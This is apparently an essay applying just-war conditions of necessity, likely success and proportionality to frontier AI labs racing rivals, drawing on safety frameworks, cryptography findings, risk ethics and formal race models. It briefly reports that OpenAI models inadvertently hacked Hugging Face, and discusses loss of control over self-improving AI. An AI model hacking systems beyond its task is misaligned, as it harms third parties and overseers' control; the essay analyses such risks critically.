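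Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But governments can also slow those states by restricting chip exports. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls, and that he thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Export controls widen that lead without making any model more dangerous. However, they do nothing about careless American labs, and they may make China less willing to negotiate.

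### Talks with China

The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

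None of this is a treaty, and no lab could rely on it as one. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War. They also think training the most advanced models may continue to require large data centers, which inspectors can monitor fairly easily. For enforcement, they suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that there are few concrete proposals.

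Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to missile strikes. Deterrence might allow more time for safety research, but a government that wrongly suspected a hidden project might bomb a data center and start a war. They can't say whether deterrence would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war, so it isn't clearly the less dangerous course.

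### Who created the emergency?

Suppose a camper carelessly starts a wildfire that is about to reach a town. The only way to save the town is to burn a farmer's field so that the fire runs out of fuel. Burning the field is necessary, but only because the camper started the fire.

The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many American states have drawn on, allows people to break the law to prevent a greater harm. But under section 3.02(2), someone who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency can't use this defense against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. The camper could therefore use it against a charge of deliberately destroying the field, but not against a charge of recklessly destroying it. The same rule applies to someone who was careless in judging that the act was necessary, which should caution labs against exaggerating how close their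 rivals are. New York is stricter and denies the defense to anyone who was at fault for the emergency.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson criticized such rules in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985) because a camper who loses his defense has a reason to let the town burn. Robinson would allow him to burn the field but hold him responsible for starting the original fire, judging him by his state of mind when he started it.

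Did the labs create the danger themselves? Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't want Google to build advanced AI first. In its 2018 Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So the company understood the danger of a race, although it had entered the field as a new competitor. Its founders could reply that Google was going ahead anyway, and that leaving Google with no serious rival would have been dangerous too. If they reasonably believed that, they weren't reckless. But in his 2015 email, Altman considered only whether anyone could stop AI and who should get there first, not how Google might respond to a new rival.

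Anthropic's founders have a better defense, because the race had already begun when they left OpenAI, and they held back their first model to avoid speeding it up. Still, they left because the pace alarmed them, and their company has become one of the strongest competitors in the field. Amodei admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing its influence against the danger of accelerating everyone else, though he believes its record supports the strategy overall.

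Robinson's point about the camper also applies here. Even if OpenAI's founders were reckless in 2015, that doesn't settle what the company should do now. If its work today lowers the danger, closing it to punish its founders would make the schoolteacher in Lagos less safe. But their recklessness would increase what the company owes her, and it would be a reason to distrust the company the next time it said it had no choice.

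The labs are still adding to the emergency. Each new frontier model gives rivals another reason to hurry, and the labs then use that hurry to justify building the next one. Someone who causes an emergency may be justified in doing some damage to contain it, but not in repeatedly creating emergencies and using each one to justify more damage. The necessity argument is weakest for anyone founding a frontier lab today, because they would be choosing to enter a race they can see is already under way.

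A lab that builds as fast as it can does not meet the necessity condition. It could test its models for longer, secure them before making them more capable, or let someone else lead. No lab has shown that the extra speed removes more danger than it adds. It is unclear whether a careful lab needs to stay near the frontier at all, because that depends on whether its rivals would slow down too, and nobody has yet made them a binding offer.

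## Likely success: what being first would have to achieve

The United States had the atomic bomb first, and the Soviet Union had one four years later. Getting a capability first doesn't stop others from getting it, so a lab that builds first has to explain how its head start would protect people and show that its plan has a reasonable chance of working.

In just war theory, Hurka explains, a war needs a "reasonable hope of success", because otherwise its destructiveness serves no purpose. This condition sets no exact probability, but Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes "reasonable" to mean that the chance is not very low.

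### When defense is hopeless

In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw ghetto fought the Germans who were deporting them to the death camp at Treblinka, knowing they would almost certainly die. Hardly anyone can accept that the fighters had no right to kill the men who were murdering them, but that would follow if killing in self-defense were justified only when it was likely to work.

The philosopher Daniel Statman tries to save the condition by changing what counts as success. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, quotes Statman's view that the fighters were defending their honor, which they could protect by resisting even if they couldn't save their lives. Hereth objects that this implies the Jews who didn't fight lost their honor, which is a cruel thing to say about victims. The philosopher Joseph Bowen objects that killing would be unnecessary if some less harmful act protected honor just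 as well.

Uniacke (2014) gives a different answer in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, arguing that states may not go to war against long odds, though individuals may defend themselves when the odds are long. She thinks the success condition depends on political leaders' authority and responsibility, which a lone victim doesn't have. But in a passage that Husak (2018) quotes in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, she says that even a lone victim can't justify force as self-defense if he believes it can't fend off the threat to any extent.

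Lang says the condition suits war because soldiers fight under orders and civilians die as well. He admits that it can seem to favor bullies, since the stronger the aggressor is, the less anyone may resist. But he thinks a government shouldn't sacrifice its people's lives for nothing.

A lab is much more like the government than like the ghetto fighters, who mostly risked lives they were about to lose anyway. The schoolteacher in Lagos isn't a soldier, and it would be no comfort to her that the lab had fought honorably. She also keeps her right not to be harmed, so the lab needs a lesser-evil justification. If the lab probably can't provide the protection it promises, very little justifies endangering her.

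Fighting a war may be the best available option even when victory is unlikely, as Lazar argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war. But a lab still has to estimate how likely building a dangerous capability is to work before it can judge whether building it is necessary or proportionate.

Estimates of a plan's chance of success can be badly wrong. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, experts expected Kyiv to fall within a week, according to Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* Estimates can also be too hopeful, especially when a plan has several steps. If a plan needs four independent steps to succeed, and each has an 80 percent chance, the plan has only about a 41 percent chance of working.

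### Finding flaws before attackers do

The simplest way to use a head start is to repair software. Engineers can use a model to find flaws and fix them before attackers get a similar model. For this to work, the lab has to keep its model away from attackers, and software makers have to write the fixes and get people to install them in time.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their models for this purpose. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April. On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

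A few days earlier, the two companies had joined Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others in an open letter. They warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on places such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also described "the defenders' window", an opportunity to fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

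Defenders have little time to prepare, because open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills by about half a year. A small hospital may take longer than that to update its systems, and it is unlikely to be one of a lab's selected partners.

The lab's own model may also do damage in the meantime. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, before the letter, OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

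Publishing a fix helps attackers too, since they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. As models get better at this comparison, organizations will have less time to install each fix. The hope of repairing software is also a better reason to give defenders good models than to want any one lab to be first, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have models that can find flaws.

### Breaking codes to protect them

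Public-key encryption, which keeps messages and web browsing private, relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might solve some of these problems.

AI had already made some progress in finding cryptographic weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stresses that neither attack affected any system in use.

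The company has since published papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods also meant to resist quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic identified an algorithm that could, in theory, solve some of the mathematical puzzles behind these methods. He sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result.

This was a good time to find such weaknesses, because organizations are only now moving to the new methods, and a weak method is much easier to drop before everyone depends on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all of them. Green also explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why people still have to check what AI finds. Anyone can check an attack that takes a few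 hours by running its code, but a subtler result may need a computer-checked proof, and experts then have to make sure it proves the right statement.

The news in December was more serious because it concerned encryption that people already use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses "have always existed". The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new standards. They plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

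*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported the next day that these two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They haven't broken encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

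Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues against slowing such research, though she wants careful disclosure. She points out that nobody can assume these discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument to defend their own testing. Both have an obvious interest in it, but they found weaknesses independently, which is evidence that she is right.

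Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't show how far a lab should develop an attack. A lab only has to know that a weakness is real before it can warn the government. Turning it into a working attack might persuade slow organizations to hurry, but it would also give spies something much more valuable to steal. A lab that paused after giving the warning would keep most of the benefit.

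Even an early warning can fail to protect people. A spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the encryption, so switching to a new method doesn't protect messages it has already copied. There may also be no secure method to switch to. Green's optimism depends on our not living in what computer scientists call Minicrypt, a hypothetical world in which public-key encryption is impossible. A replacement was ready this December because cryptographers, worried about quantum computers, had spent years designing and testing one in public.

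### Why an existing flaw makes a better case

Labs that look for flaws in encryption don't create those flaws, and a worse actor could have found and used them without the labs. Repairing a flaw also protects users from every attacker who would exploit it, and the repair keeps working even if the lab later falls behind.

A superintelligence that nobody can control isn't dangerous until somebody builds it. If a lab builds one before a careless rival does and nothing goes wrong, the rival can still build another, so the lab's success hasn't fixed anything. The same applies to a model that can design new pathogens, some of which might never have existed otherwise.

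Unlike the engineer's inspection, a model that finds flaws can do harm, because it can attack systems by itself and thieves can copy it. A lab can reduce this danger by running the model in-house and sharing only what it finds, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did with their discoveries in December. This is much harder if the lab wants to sell the model.

### Defense and deterrence

Some threats can't be fixed quickly, so a lab might use its head start to help governments stockpile vaccines or help banks move to new encryption. This works only if the defenses spread faster than the means of attack and the lab tells defenders what they need to know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing gives labs a reason to keep secrets, because competitors can copy ideas that a lab shares. A lab that worries more about its lead will therefore be less willing to share information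 with defenders.

A government could also use a powerful model to deter others from misusing theirs, by threatening to retaliate. They would have to know about the model and believe the threat, which is difficult to achieve with cyberattacks. A government can parade its missiles, but if it shows how it would break into a rival's network, the rival can fix the vulnerability. Threats are also useless against a terrorist nobody can identify.

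Deterrence could make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might each believe they had a good chance of winning and go to war. Some analysts also worry that AI could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines. Even if AI couldn't do this, a government that feared losing its submarines might launch its own weapons sooner in a crisis.

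### Whether rivals follow a good example

A race to the top protects people only if the careful lab's practices are good enough, rivals adopt them, and companies keep following them when they become expensive. The best evidence for such a race is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the nonprofit now called METR. The company promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish their own frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy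 a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

That is fast progress, and Anthropic deserves some of the credit. But Anthropic wasn't ahead when it set this example, since the leading model in September 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Governments and nonprofits were also pressing for frameworks, so it is hard to know how much competition between labs contributed to their spread.

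Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The pilot is also some evidence of rising standards, but it didn't require either company to give up any of its lead.

The companies have been much less firm about promises that would require them to give up their lead. Anthropic's 2023 policy already had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would consult governments before using the exception. The standard for using it is about as strict as Walzer's standard for a supreme emergency.

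Later exceptions were easier to meet. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce its decision publicly. It would also have to judge that changing its safeguards didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep them stronger than the other developer's.

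In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Time magazine reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

These clauses make the race justification company policy. Each is understandable by itself, because a lab's safeguards protect fewer people once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without them. But if every lab has such a clause, the first one to lower its standards gives all the others permission to lower theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival's standards would help only a little, since it could keep that promise while lowering its own.

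The frameworks still affect what companies do, as OpenAI's limits on Astra suggest, though the government may deserve part of the credit. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and has occasionally slowed them down. Overall, the record shows a race to the top only in the easier parts of safety. Labs have copied practices such as publishing policies and running tests, but they have weakened the promise to stop.

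### Dominating everyone else

A lab or country might hope to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no worse actor could threaten anyone, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this is likely. People who expect it seem to imagine a level of capability at which the leader can dominate even a rival one level behind. But progress may be smoother, so that an AI at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so the leader would have to gain many levels in that time.

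Turning better AI into military power also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast factories can make them. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

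A lead is also hard to keep, because followers can catch up in several ways:

- Theft: a powerful state can probably steal a model's weights at the labs' current level of security, and AI systems may increasingly help thieves run what they steal.
- Copying: rivals can train their models on a leader's outputs, and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them.
- Open release: once any developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, everyone has it.

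Even an announcement can help followers. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods in December, but every rival now knows that there are weaknesses to find. A government that believed an opponent was about to dominate it might also sabotage or bomb the opponent's data centers. A lead might therefore be most dangerous to its holder just before it became decisive.

The best reply is that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous before anyone can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, and it looks more plausible now than when they wrote in 2025, since Amodei says that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But they argue that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no company or government would have the advantage. A lab that relies on this reply must therefore show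 that it could control AI when control would be hardest.

### Spending a lead on safety

A lab could also use its lead to slow down and make its next model safer. Amodei hopes democracies will use part of their lead this way. For this to work, the lab would have to notice the danger, be willing to stop, and know what to do with the extra time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model of Carlsmith's to explain why racing makes it harder for a lab to stay safe. In this model, a lab is safe as long as it doesn't build systems more capable than it can handle. Tests can show that it is about to exceed that limit, but the warning is useful only if the lab can stop, and competition makes stopping harder. Racing also leaves less time to study each model. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

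Suppose a lab would normally spend 12 months on each generation, giving its safety researchers 48 months to study four generations. If the lab races and halves that time, they have 24 months. Even if racing wins a six-month lead and the lab spends all of it on safety, they have 30. To make up for the 24 months lost, each month of the lead would have to be worth four of the earlier ones.

That is possible, since the newest models may be the most useful to study. The lab can also reply that its rivals wouldn't have waited 48 months, though that depends partly on whether its own speed makes them hurry.

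If a lab is seven months ahead and spends all seven on safety research, it will have no lead left to dominate or deter anyone. Someone arguing for building first therefore can't count the same months both as time for safety research and as a lead over rivals. When the rival catches up, its model will be as dangerous as it would have been otherwise, unless the lab has found safety methods that the rival is willing to use.

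A lab meets the likely-success condition when it uses a model to find existing flaws that defenders can repair in time. Trying to gain a decisive strategic advantage does not meet it, and deterrence does little better because it can fail in too many ways. It is unclear whether setting an example or using a lead to work on safety would succeed, because both depend on labs slowing down when they have a lot to lose by it, and the labs have left themselves free not to.

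## Proportionality: comparing the risk added with the risk removed

A plan that is likely to work can still be too dangerous to carry out. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war. But according to Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, most people think defending the country by force would have been horribly wrong, because it risked a global nuclear war.

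A frontier lab risks causing a catastrophe in order to prevent one, so it has to compare two dangers of a similar kind. A simple model of this comparison shows what would have to be true for building the dangerous capability to be the safer choice.

### A model with five numbers

Suppose that a careful lab is deciding whether to build a dangerous capability, and that there is one worse actor. The answer depends on five quantities:

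- *w*: the chance of a catastrophe if the worse actor is first
- *c*: the chance of a catastrophe if the lab is first
- *s*: the chance that the lab is first, if it builds
- *q*: the chance that the worse actor builds the capability if the lab abstains
- *a*: the risk the lab adds by making everyone hurry

The model assumes that there is no catastrophe if nobody builds, and that somebody certainly builds if the lab does.

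If the lab abstains, the risk is *qw*. If it builds, the risk is *sc* + (1 − *s*)*w* + *a*. The first two terms can also be written as *w* − *s*(*w* − *c*), so building lowers the total risk only if

*s*(*w* − *c*) > (1 − *q*)*w* + *a*

The left side is the lab's safety advantage multiplied by its chance of being first. The right side is the risk that building adds, since the lab gives up the chance that nobody would have built the capability and makes everyone hurry.

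As an invented example, let *w* be 20 percent, *c* 10 percent, *s* 0.4, *q* 0.95 and *a* 2 percentage points. If the lab abstains, the risk is 19 percent. If it builds, the risk is 4 + 12 + 2, or 18 percent, so building is slightly safer. But if *q* is 0.85, the risk of abstaining falls to 17 percent, and building becomes more dangerous.

If *c* equals *w*, the left side is zero, so building can't lower the risk. A lab that is no safer than its rival therefore can't use this argument to justify building, even if it is certain that the rival will go ahead.

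The table shows how far each number can move before the answer changes, with the other four held at their values from the first example.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Building lowers the risk only if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | 20% | above about 17% |
| *c* | 10% | below 12.5% |
| *s* | 0.4 | above 0.3 |
| *q* | 0.95 | above 0.9 |
| *a* | 2 points | below 3 points |

Informed people could easily disagree by more than this about any of the five. Small errors also add up. Suppose a lab is slightly biased in its own favor and puts *w* at 22 percent, *c* at 9, *s* at 0.45, *q* at 0.97 and *a* at 1.5 points. Building then seems to lower the risk by almost 4 points. A critic who shifts each number about as far in the other direction (18, 11, 0.35, 0.93 and 2.5) would find that building raises the risk by more than a point.

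Hansson (2004) warns in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people almost never know the probabilities in real decisions, and that treating them as known is a simplification. A lab therefore can't rely on the model to decide what to do, but can use it to identify which facts it needs.

It also leaves out things that matter, including the possibility that other labs may be careful too. Suppose that careful labs would be first 30 percent of the time without this lab and 40 percent of the time with it. If the chance that anyone builds without this lab remains 0.95, the risk from abstaining is only about 16 percent. The risk from building is still 18 percent, so building is now clearly worse. The lab's own chance of winning is the wrong number to use, because many of its wins would come at the expense of other careful labs.

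The model also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose *w* is split evenly between the chance that people lose control of AI and the chance of a lasting dictatorship, while *c* and *a* consist entirely of loss of control. Building then cuts the chance of dictatorship from 9.5 percent to 6 but raises the chance of losing control from 9.5 percent to 12. The total still falls by one percentage point, but anyone who thinks losing control would be more than 1.4 times as bad as dictatorship should want the lab to abstain.

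### Harm done and harm prevented

In the first example, the lab adds 6 points of risk, 4 from its own AI and 2 from the hurry. It cuts the risk from the worse actor by 7 points, from 19 to 12. If causing harm is no worse than failing to prevent it, the reduction outweighs the added risk. But anyone who weighs harm caused more than about 1.17 times as heavily as harm prevented must reject the trade.

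Most people give more weight to harm done than to harm allowed. The extra weight is greatest for deliberate killing, as in threshold deontology, but the labs don't intend to kill anyone, so any harm they do gets a smaller extra weight. Hurka thinks that an army may save its own soldiers instead of a slightly smaller number of enemy civilians. But if saving the soldiers means killing the civilians as a side effect, he thinks it must save "rather more" soldiers, though he doesn't give a figure.

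The labs' case is very sensitive to that missing figure. If harm done counts double, the lab's 6 points weigh as much as 12, far more than the 7 it removes. To justify building, the lab would then have to bring *c* below 3.75 percent, making it more than five times as safe as the worse actor.

The lab has a good reply. In Hurka's example, the soldiers and the civilians are different people. Here the schoolteacher in Lagos faces a 19 percent risk if the lab abstains and an 18 percent risk if it builds. It would be odd to protect her rights by leaving her in greater danger. I think this removes much of the reason for giving extra weight to harm the lab causes, as long as her risk really falls. But the lab makes the estimate and has a lot to gain from the answer, so she should want a margin much wider than one point before relying on it.

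### Who answers for the hurry

Counting *a* against the lab is a choice, because the rivals decide for themselves to hurry. If we blame the rivals for those 2 points but still subtract them from the risk removed, the lab creates 4 points and removes a net 5. The project is then proportionate as long as harm done gets no more than 1.25 times the weight of harm prevented. If the 2 points don't count at all, the limit rises to 1.75.

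Hurka discusses a similar case, in which a country is about to repel an attack from its eastern neighbor. It knows that if it succeeds, its western neighbor will see how useful an army is, which will start an arms race and then a war farther west. Hurka doubts that the distant war should count heavily against the country's right to defend itself, since many people would blame those who start that war. But he finds the objection much more persuasive when a country intervenes on someone else's behalf. A lab that says it is acting for humanity looks more like the intervening country than the one under attack.

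Hurka also considers a rule that would reduce our responsibility when other people's bad choices only affect how much harm our own act does. An army that bombed a city's water plants might be less responsible for later deaths if the government could have repaired the plants and didn't. The rule would not reduce our responsibility when someone else's choice starts a new source of harm, as a Soviet nuclear attack would have done in 1968. A rival's rushed training run is also a new source of harm, so the lab would have to count it under this rule. Hurka leaves open whether the rule is correct.

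A lab that wants to leave *a* out faces another difficulty, because the discount applies to other people's wrongful choices. The rivals may be hurrying for the same reason the lab gives for building. If that reason makes the lab's conduct right, the lab can't easily call the rivals' conduct wrong.

### Whether profits and cures count

So far, the only benefit counted is a lower risk of catastrophe. Labs also expect profits, economic growth and cures for diseases, and counting these too could make almost any risk seem worth taking.

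Hurka argues that many real benefits don't count toward proportionality. The Second World War ended the Depression, but an otherwise disproportionate war can't become acceptable because it will end a recession or speed up scientific research. The benefits that count are those in the war's just cause, such as stopping an invasion, and those from a short list of further aims that become legitimate once there is a just cause. One such aim is deterring future aggressors, which Hurka thinks may have done more to justify Britain's war over the Falkland Islands than the islands themselves did.

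Economic benefits can count if they follow from achieving the just cause. Hurka imagines that Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil. Ending the occupation would have prevented a worldwide economic loss, which would have been a reason to fight. But if military spending revives the economy, that benefit doesn't count, because it comes only from the means of fighting.

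By this test, a lab's profits don't count, because they don't come from keeping the capability away from a worse actor. Most cures don't count for the same reason. Medical progress that a rival's catastrophe would have destroyed would count, however, since saving it is part of preventing the catastrophe.

Hurka thinks that nearly every kind of harm counts, including economic harm, but that only some benefits do. A lab that used this standard would have to count the jobs its models eliminated but could not count the growth they produced. McMahan gives a reason in *Proportionality And Just Cause* (2014) for thinking that not every benefit can count, even if leaving some out sounds unfair. A successful aggressor benefits from his conquest, and nobody would subtract his gains from his victims' losses.

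One could object that cures save lives, so they matter much more than a rise in national income. Societies also accept some road deaths in exchange for faster travel. I think cures could therefore help justify some risks, especially if the people at risk had a say and would get the medicines. But that argument doesn't depend on a worse actor, so a lab that says it is building only because of its rivals can't use cures to justify building if doing so adds more risk than it removes.

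### Risks nobody agreed to

The people at risk have not agreed to bear it. The philosopher Martin Smith discusses the view that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, even when no harm results. Such a right would explain why a drunk driver wrongs even the people he doesn't hit. But nearly everything people do, even making toast, puts others at some risk, so a right without limits would forbid nearly everything.

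In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues against the view that building AI is wrong because it might kill others. Drivers may run someone over, and anyone who stops for a chat may pass on the flu, so an act can't be wrong merely because it puts other people's lives at risk. Decker adds that once people start arguing about how large a risk is too large, they have accepted that only consequences matter.

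The first point is right, but the second doesn't follow. *Risk Ethics* compares a driver who has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian, which is unacceptable, with one whose chance is 1 in a billion, which is fine. Someone can reject the first risk and accept the second without believing that only consequences matter. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, bases a theory of risk on rights. In this theory, everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, and also a limited right to do things that put others at risk.

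The lab in the first example creates a risk of 6 percent, or about 1 in 17. That is about 60 million times the risk from the acceptable driver and not much less than the risk from the reckless one. Most people also drive or depend on driving, so they endanger one another and share the benefits. The lab endangers the teacher in Lagos, who doesn't train frontier models and so doesn't impose a similar risk in return.

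Decker mainly argues that everyone will die anyway, so extinction would only change when people die, whereas advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent death. Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of dying in exchange for immortality. One reader replied that if only people now alive matter, bringing their deaths forward is "a really big deal". Even if many people would accept that risk for themselves, they would not be entitled to impose it on others.

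McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, points out that some risks are acceptable only if the person exposed to them agrees, while others are acceptable without consent. McCarthy adds that, at least in some cases, whoever imposes a risk must compensate a person it harms. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people severely harmed by activities that are risky but very good for society. Endörfer works within contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The answer depends on the version of the theory. A lab that lowers the teacher's risk from 19 percent to 18 has a strong defense if people may object only to their prospects beforehand, but a weaker one if they may also object to the harm they end up suffering.

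Compensation can't make a large AI risk acceptable in the way it might for a chemical plant, because an extinction would leave nobody to pay. A lab could compensate the victims of a limited accident if it had the money.

### When many labs make the same estimate

Even honest estimates can lead to too much building if enough people make them. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who could each do something that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if she estimates that acting will do more good than harm. Some estimates are too high and some too low, so a harmful act will happen if even one person's estimate is high enough.

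If an act's harm equals the typical error in people's estimates, the paper's formula gives one person acting alone about a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent. In 1859, many people in Australia could have released rabbits, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He expected "little harm", but the rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

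Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone in this position to become less willing to act alone. People can share what they know, vote on the question, or require a larger estimated benefit before acting. If the net benefits of possible acts vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them, each person in a group of four should act only when she estimates a benefit at least as large as the typical error. An estimated gain of one point, as in the first example, would not be enough for a lab whose estimates are typically wrong by three points.

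The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply perfectly to the race justification, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act is equally good or bad whoever does it, while a lab claims that building is less dangerous when it does the building. But each lab has to estimate how much safer it is than its rivals, and the labs that overestimate this the most are the most likely to build. The labs already in the race are therefore a biased sample, because people with more modest estimates may never have founded a lab.

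The same problem can prevent restraint. If a pause requires every lab's agreement, the lab that most underestimates its benefits can block it. Scientists have sometimes avoided this. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

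*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that acting alone has often done good. As it notes, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is a good reason to tolerate dissidents and leakers, but a weaker reason to tolerate lone decisions that could kill everyone, because the benefits of many good leaks can't make up for human extinction.

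### What formal models of a race find

The five-number model takes the risk from hurrying as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, try to explain where it comes from. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a matter of luck, but it chooses its level of caution, from none to complete. A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is the chance that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

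The teams also differ from a single planner because they care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity. It ranges from zero, where a team doesn't mind losing to a rival that builds AI safely, to full enmity, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when the greatest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

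| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 42% |
| 2 teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 60% | 67% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |

These percentages are useful for the pattern they show, not as forecasts, since real labs lose customers and face prosecution if they are careless. At full enmity, when nobody knows any team's skill, a fifth team raises the danger from 75 percent to 80, so in this model *a* is 5 percentage points for that team alone. However, if each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, additional teams can make a disaster less likely, because the winner will probably be skilled enough not to take chances.

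Enmity between labs complicates the race justification. The worse a lab thinks its rival's victory would be, the more caution it will give up to win. A lab that started out safer than its rivals could lose that advantage because it feared them.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies what he calls "benevolent preemption", in which an actor rushes to be first because it thinks its rivals are less safe. He assumes that there are two players, that the winner takes the whole prize, and that both suffer equally if the AI turns out to be unsafe.

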